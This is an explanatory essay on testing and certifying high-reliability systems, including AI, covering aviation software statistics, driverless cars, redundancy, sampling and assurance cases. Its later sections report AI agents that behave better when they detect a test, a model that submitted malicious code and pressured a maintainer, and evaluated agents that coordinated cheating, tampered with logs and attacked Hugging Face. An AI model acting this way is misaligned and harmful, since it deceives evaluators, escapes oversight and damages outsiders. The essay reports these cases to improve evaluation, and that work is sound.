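Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. The usual requirement for a critical system in civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this as reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in any given critical system, and each aircraft has several of these systems.

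Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software for the reliability that life-critical systems need. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time to a failure is about 10 billion hours. A laboratory that runs one copy would wait more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

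Engineers can also fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement, but this can still take far too long. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the reliability goal, and finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later one takes longer to find and fixing it helps less.

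Littlewood and Strigini asked what a period without failures says about the future. For an observer with no earlier opinion about the system, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without a failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and a 9% chance of another 10,000. An engineer who wants a 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure must first observe a billion failure-free hours.

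Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years, and testers could shorten it further by using several computers. Some AI products may qualify, such as one that decides once a day whether to shut down a machine. But testers also have to produce realistic inputs and check the outputs, which often takes far longer than running the product.

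Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that computers have become fast enough since 1993 to make very long simulated tests feasible. They argue that with so many trials, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the method of marking results can be trusted. They also reject the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit for all software. What a laboratory can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

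Most AI products can be far less reliable than aircraft. If a factory can tolerate a detector that misses 5% of scratched parts, it can check that the detector meets this limit by testing it on a few hundred scratched parts. The 1993 arguments apply to products that can kill people or cause enormous losses by failing once, and to products used so often that even a tiny failure rate harms many people.

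### Driverless cars

In 2013, human drivers in the United States had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure formula to this rate. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

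That assumes the cars cause no deaths. If they cause deaths at about the same rate as human drivers, measuring the rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. But the calculation requires those miles to be free of deaths, and Waymo's main results combine deaths with serious injuries. Those results also leave out freeways and cover five cities that get hardly any snow. Waymo also changed its software over the several years in which the taxis drove these miles.

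The data are much more informative about crashes with serious injuries or deaths, because these are more common. Waymo had about three, whereas human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Even allowing for chance, Waymo's rate is very probably less than a sixth of the human rate. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it uses crash reports that the company must file with the American road safety regulator. An independent study of about 50 million miles, covered by TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

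A count of failures depends on how failure is defined. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so this death would probably count against it if Dallas were among the five cities. A test that counted only the software's mistakes might leave it out. With perhaps three deaths expected over the whole distance, including or excluding one could change the result.

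Kalra and Paddock were right that no company could collect this evidence before release. Waymo's record doesn't refute them, because nearly all of it came from carrying passengers after release. In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini also calls their conclusion right if miles without accidents are the only evidence of safety.

### Other evidence

Makers and laboratories usually have evidence besides the test results. They may know how similar products performed, add a second safeguard, or release the product to a few users first. Each of these can reduce how much the test has to prove, though often by less than expected.

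Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for predicting from a maker's record whether its next product will meet its goal. If all *n* earlier products built with the same method met their goal, and the observer started with no opinion, the chance that the next one does is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product falls short. The formula also assumes that the new product is like the old ones, so ten good scratch detectors are little evidence that the same maker's first chatbot will meet its goal.

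Redundancy can help a lot if the safeguards fail for different reasons. Suppose two AI systems check each payment for fraud, and each misses 1 fraud in 1,000. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same fraud one time in a million. But suppose that 1% of frauds are unusually hard to spot, that each system independently misses 10% of those, and that neither misses any others. Each system still misses 1 fraud in 1,000, but both now miss the same fraud one time in 10,000, 100 times as often as in the first case. In experiments where different teams wrote versions of the same program, combining the versions also helped much less than it would have if their failures were independent.

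When a bank uses an AI system to detect fraud, an ordinary program that refuses every transfer above €100 is often a better second safeguard than another AI system. Its limit doesn't depend on how hard a fraud is to recognise, and a tester can check it by reading the code and trying amounts on either side of €100. The bank then has to rely on the AI system only for transfers of €100 or less.

Staged release gathers evidence while few people are exposed. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could start with less demanding requirements, as long as everyone recognised this as a political decision about acceptable risk. After 30,000 trials without a failure had put its assistant's failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a bank could let the assistant answer 10,000 questions in the first month. If the rate were as high as 1 in 10,000, the bank would expect one wrong answer that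 month.

But those first customers are part of the test. Testing on them is fair if the bank notices mistakes and can refund the money, but it is much harder to defend for a product whose failure could kill someone. The test also works only if the bank checks the answers, because a customer who overpays after a wrong answer may never complain, and the bank may then count the failure as a success.

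### Conditions nobody listed

The 3/*n* bound holds only if the trials resemble actual use. Suppose a laboratory writes 30,000 questions about a bank's fees but overlooks joint accounts. Joint accounts make up 0.5% of customers' questions, and the assistant gets half of those wrong. The assistant can still pass all 30,000 trials, and the laboratory will then report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 when the real rate is 1 in 400, 25 times the bound. Another 30,000 questions on the same topics wouldn't reveal the problem.

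Mechanical engineers can guard against surprises by testing under harsher conditions than they expect in use. A shelf that holds 200 kg will also hold 100 kg. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no such general measure of stress, because specific combinations of events cause its failures. An assistant that answers a complicated mortgage question may still fail on a simple one about joint accounts.

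Software testers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, but according to Huo and colleagues, there is no widely accepted measure of when an AI agent has been tested enough. They cite evidence from open-source agent projects that only about 7–8% of tests cover matters such as security, speed or fault handling, so whole groups of conditions may be tested very little.

The best remedy is to draw questions at random from real use. A random sample of 30,000 customer questions would include about 150 on joint accounts, even if the laboratory hadn't thought of joint accounts in advance. The assistant would get about 75 of them wrong.

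A random sample can also be used to estimate how much it leaves out. The laboratory sorts the questions by topic and counts the topics that appear exactly once. Dividing this count by the number of questions in the sample estimates the share of future questions that will be on topics missing from the sample. If 30 topics appear once among 10,000 questions, about 0.3% of future questions will be on new topics. The laboratory doesn't know what those topics are or whether the assistant can handle them. It therefore cannot support a claim that the assistant fails on only 1 in 10,000 of all questions, because the failure rate would be about 30 times as high if the assistant failed on every new topic.

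Testing a product on a sample of past use predicts its reliability only if future use resembles past use, which a test cannot prove. New products have no past use to sample from, and distribution shift can make even a good sample out of date. Quartz (2026) reports a similar reservation about Waymo, whose cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. No number of miles on those roads can show how the cars would perform on an unmapped mountain road.

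### Products that notice the test

Unlike a scratch detector, a language model may detect that it is being tested, for example because a customer has an obviously invented name or a task looks like a puzzle. If it behaves better when it detects a test, the result will overstate how well it behaves in normal use.

Suppose an agent breaks its rules in 2% of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the laboratory's tasks, it will break the rules in only 0.2% of them. More trials would make the 0.2% estimate more precise but no closer to 2%. Tests can also overstate the rate, since an agent that believes a task isn't real may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

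A case from the UK AI Security Institute shows how hard this is to measure. In July 2026, one of the institute's tests reached a real software project. According to its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

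The institute then replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked no less often, although it often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. So it probably wasn't attacking only because it took the target to be invented. But the replay doesn't settle the question, because a model that suspects a test may not believe what the testers tell it.

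Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and were more likely to state that they were in a test. They may have better values, or they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. A lower attack rate is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than it would be for a product that can't recognise a test. Counting these statements doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

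A laboratory can make tests harder for an agent to recognise by building them from real tasks with the names changed. It can also run versions of the same task with and without obvious signs of a test. If the agent breaks the rules equally often in all of them, recognising a test probably has little effect on its behaviour in that task. The best check is to compare the test results with a random sample of the agent's work in actual use, but this detects dangerous behaviour only after release.

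### Agents that attack the test

In a larger incident the same month, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation, ExploitGym, was meant to measure cybersecurity skills. OpenAI and two outside organisations published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

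The agents ran in separate sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments. But according to a summary by the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. Within four hours they had a method that worked throughout the evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and also tried to tamper with the logs. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined.

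If the scoring program in an evaluation of AI agents accepts a cheat, the score overstates how many tasks an agent can do as intended. The agents' results also aren't independent once they share methods. A laboratory that treated 1,200 communicating agents as 1,200 separate trials would greatly overstate its certainty, because one discovery could change all the results at once. If agents can alter the logs, the laboratory may also lose the evidence that they cheated.

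The incident is not a reason to give up testing agents. The investigators could reconstruct much of what happened from the agents' records and messages, and they learned things about the agents that scores alone would not have shown. Laboratories should keep the scoring program and the logs on computers that the agents cannot reach, and have someone read a sample of the successful runs. They should also check for contact between runs before treating the results as independent.

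Both incidents also show that a test can put outsiders at risk. In an ordinary security test, the target's owner agrees beforehand, but neither Hugging Face nor the software project's maintainer had agreed. Laboratories that test capable agents therefore have to analyze the risks of the test itself, have someone watch it while it runs, and be able to stop it immediately.

The more realistic a test is, the harder it is to contain. The British test ran with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, which made it more realistic and more dangerous. Cutting off the internet and using imitation websites protects outsiders, but may make it easier for the model to recognise that it is being tested. A reasonable compromise is to start with imitations and then allow limited access to real services whose owners have agreed, with a person approving every action that could affect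 anyone else. This is slow and expensive, so the laboratory will complete fewer trials and get a weaker statistical bound.

### From a test result to trust

Even a perfect measurement of how often a product fails wouldn't show whether people should trust the product. A factory could use a very accurate scratch detector to dock workers' pay for every scratched part, even when a machine caused the scratch. The detector would get the same test results if the factory used it to choose which parts to repaint.

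Trustworthiness also depends on whether anyone can overrule the product and what happens to people it harms. If a bank's assistant gives 100,000 answers a month and gets one in 1,000 wrong, it will give about 100 wrong answers a month. Some customers will lose money, and whether they get it back depends on the bank's complaints department rather than the model.

Laboratories can submit a complaint about a wrong answer from a bank's AI assistant and record how long the bank takes to correct it, or switch the assistant to a faulty version and see whether the staff notice. But they can't establish whether the bank should use an assistant for this purpose at all. Owotogbe and colleagues note that measures to make a product more robust can reduce its accuracy, fairness or privacy, and somebody has to decide which matters more.

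### Assurance cases

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Engineers call an assurance case a *safety case* when its main claim is about safety. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are safe enough before it releases new software, and later checks that decision against its crash statistics.

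For a bank's assistant, with invented details, part of the case might be:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers give a wrong fee | 3,000 random customer questions without a failure | Customers start asking different questions |
| The assistant cannot transfer money | Inspection of its permissions | An update gives it a new tool |
| Staff find and correct mistakes | Records of weekly checks on planted errors | The bank cuts the staff who do the checks |
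| Customers get their money back | A refund policy and a sample of complaints | The bank rejects valid claims |

The table shows that the laboratory's test supports only the first row, which evidence is missing, and when the bank has to revise the case. This is an improvement on a certificate that reports only a score.

An assurance case cannot replace missing evidence, however. Suppose a maker argues that its product fails less than once in a million uses, and a reviewer is 99% sure that the argument is sound. If it isn't, the failure rate might be 1 in 1,000. The overall chance of failure on the next use is then up to

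0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. A 1% doubt about the argument makes the result 11 times worse than the claim, and more detailed calculations inside the argument won't help unless they reduce that doubt.

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, points out that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are unlikely enough are often wrong. He adds that honest engineers can easily overlook a weak step when they know which conclusion they need, so the problem is not human wickedness.

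Certifiers may also be tempted to rely on an argument when measurement is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini argued that the aviation software standard of the time in effect required a very low failure rate, treated that rate as unprovable, and then allowed software to be certified by some other, insufficient method. In 2011 they complained that requirements had become even stricter without matching progress in checking them. The protection system of a planned British nuclear power station had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for an earlier station.

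An assurance case helps if it makes a gap visible and someone acts on it, for instance by restricting the product's use, but it does harm if its documents hide the gap. Reviewers can guard against this by trying to refute each claim, and the maker should state in advance what observation would make it withdraw the product. Because the maker usually writes the case, the reviewer's independence matters as much here as in any other test.

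### When a statistical test is enough

TÜV AUSTRIA is more confident in testing. Schweighofer and colleagues argue that its method of testing random samples from a defined application domain provides "transparent and reproducible evidence of model quality in real-world settings". They consider the test a sound basis for certification, though they don't rely on it alone.

Defining the conditions a certificate covers is a good way to handle unlisted ones, because a buyer can read the definition and see what the laboratory did not test. If the definition covers red and blue parts from machine A, the certificate does not cover silver parts or parts from machine B. Without a statistical test, a certifier would have no measurement of its own.

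This is convincing for the scratch detector. The factory controls the camera, the lamp and the parts, so the laboratory can sample from the actual application domain. The acceptable error rates are high enough to measure with a few hundred parts of each kind, and the detector can't recognise a test. It still needs monitoring, but neither the objections in the 1993 papers nor the incidents of July 2026 justify rejecting its certificate.

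The approach is harder to apply to a public chatbot, because users can type anything and attackers choose their questions deliberately. It is harder still to apply to an agent, because an agent's inputs depend on its earlier actions and the laboratory can't draw them all beforehand. The laboratory can sample starting tasks and run the agent on each, but a rare early action may lead to situations that occur in none of the sampled runs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had started with evaluation tasks in separate sandboxes, and a definition of the application domain based on those tasks would not have included an attack on another company.
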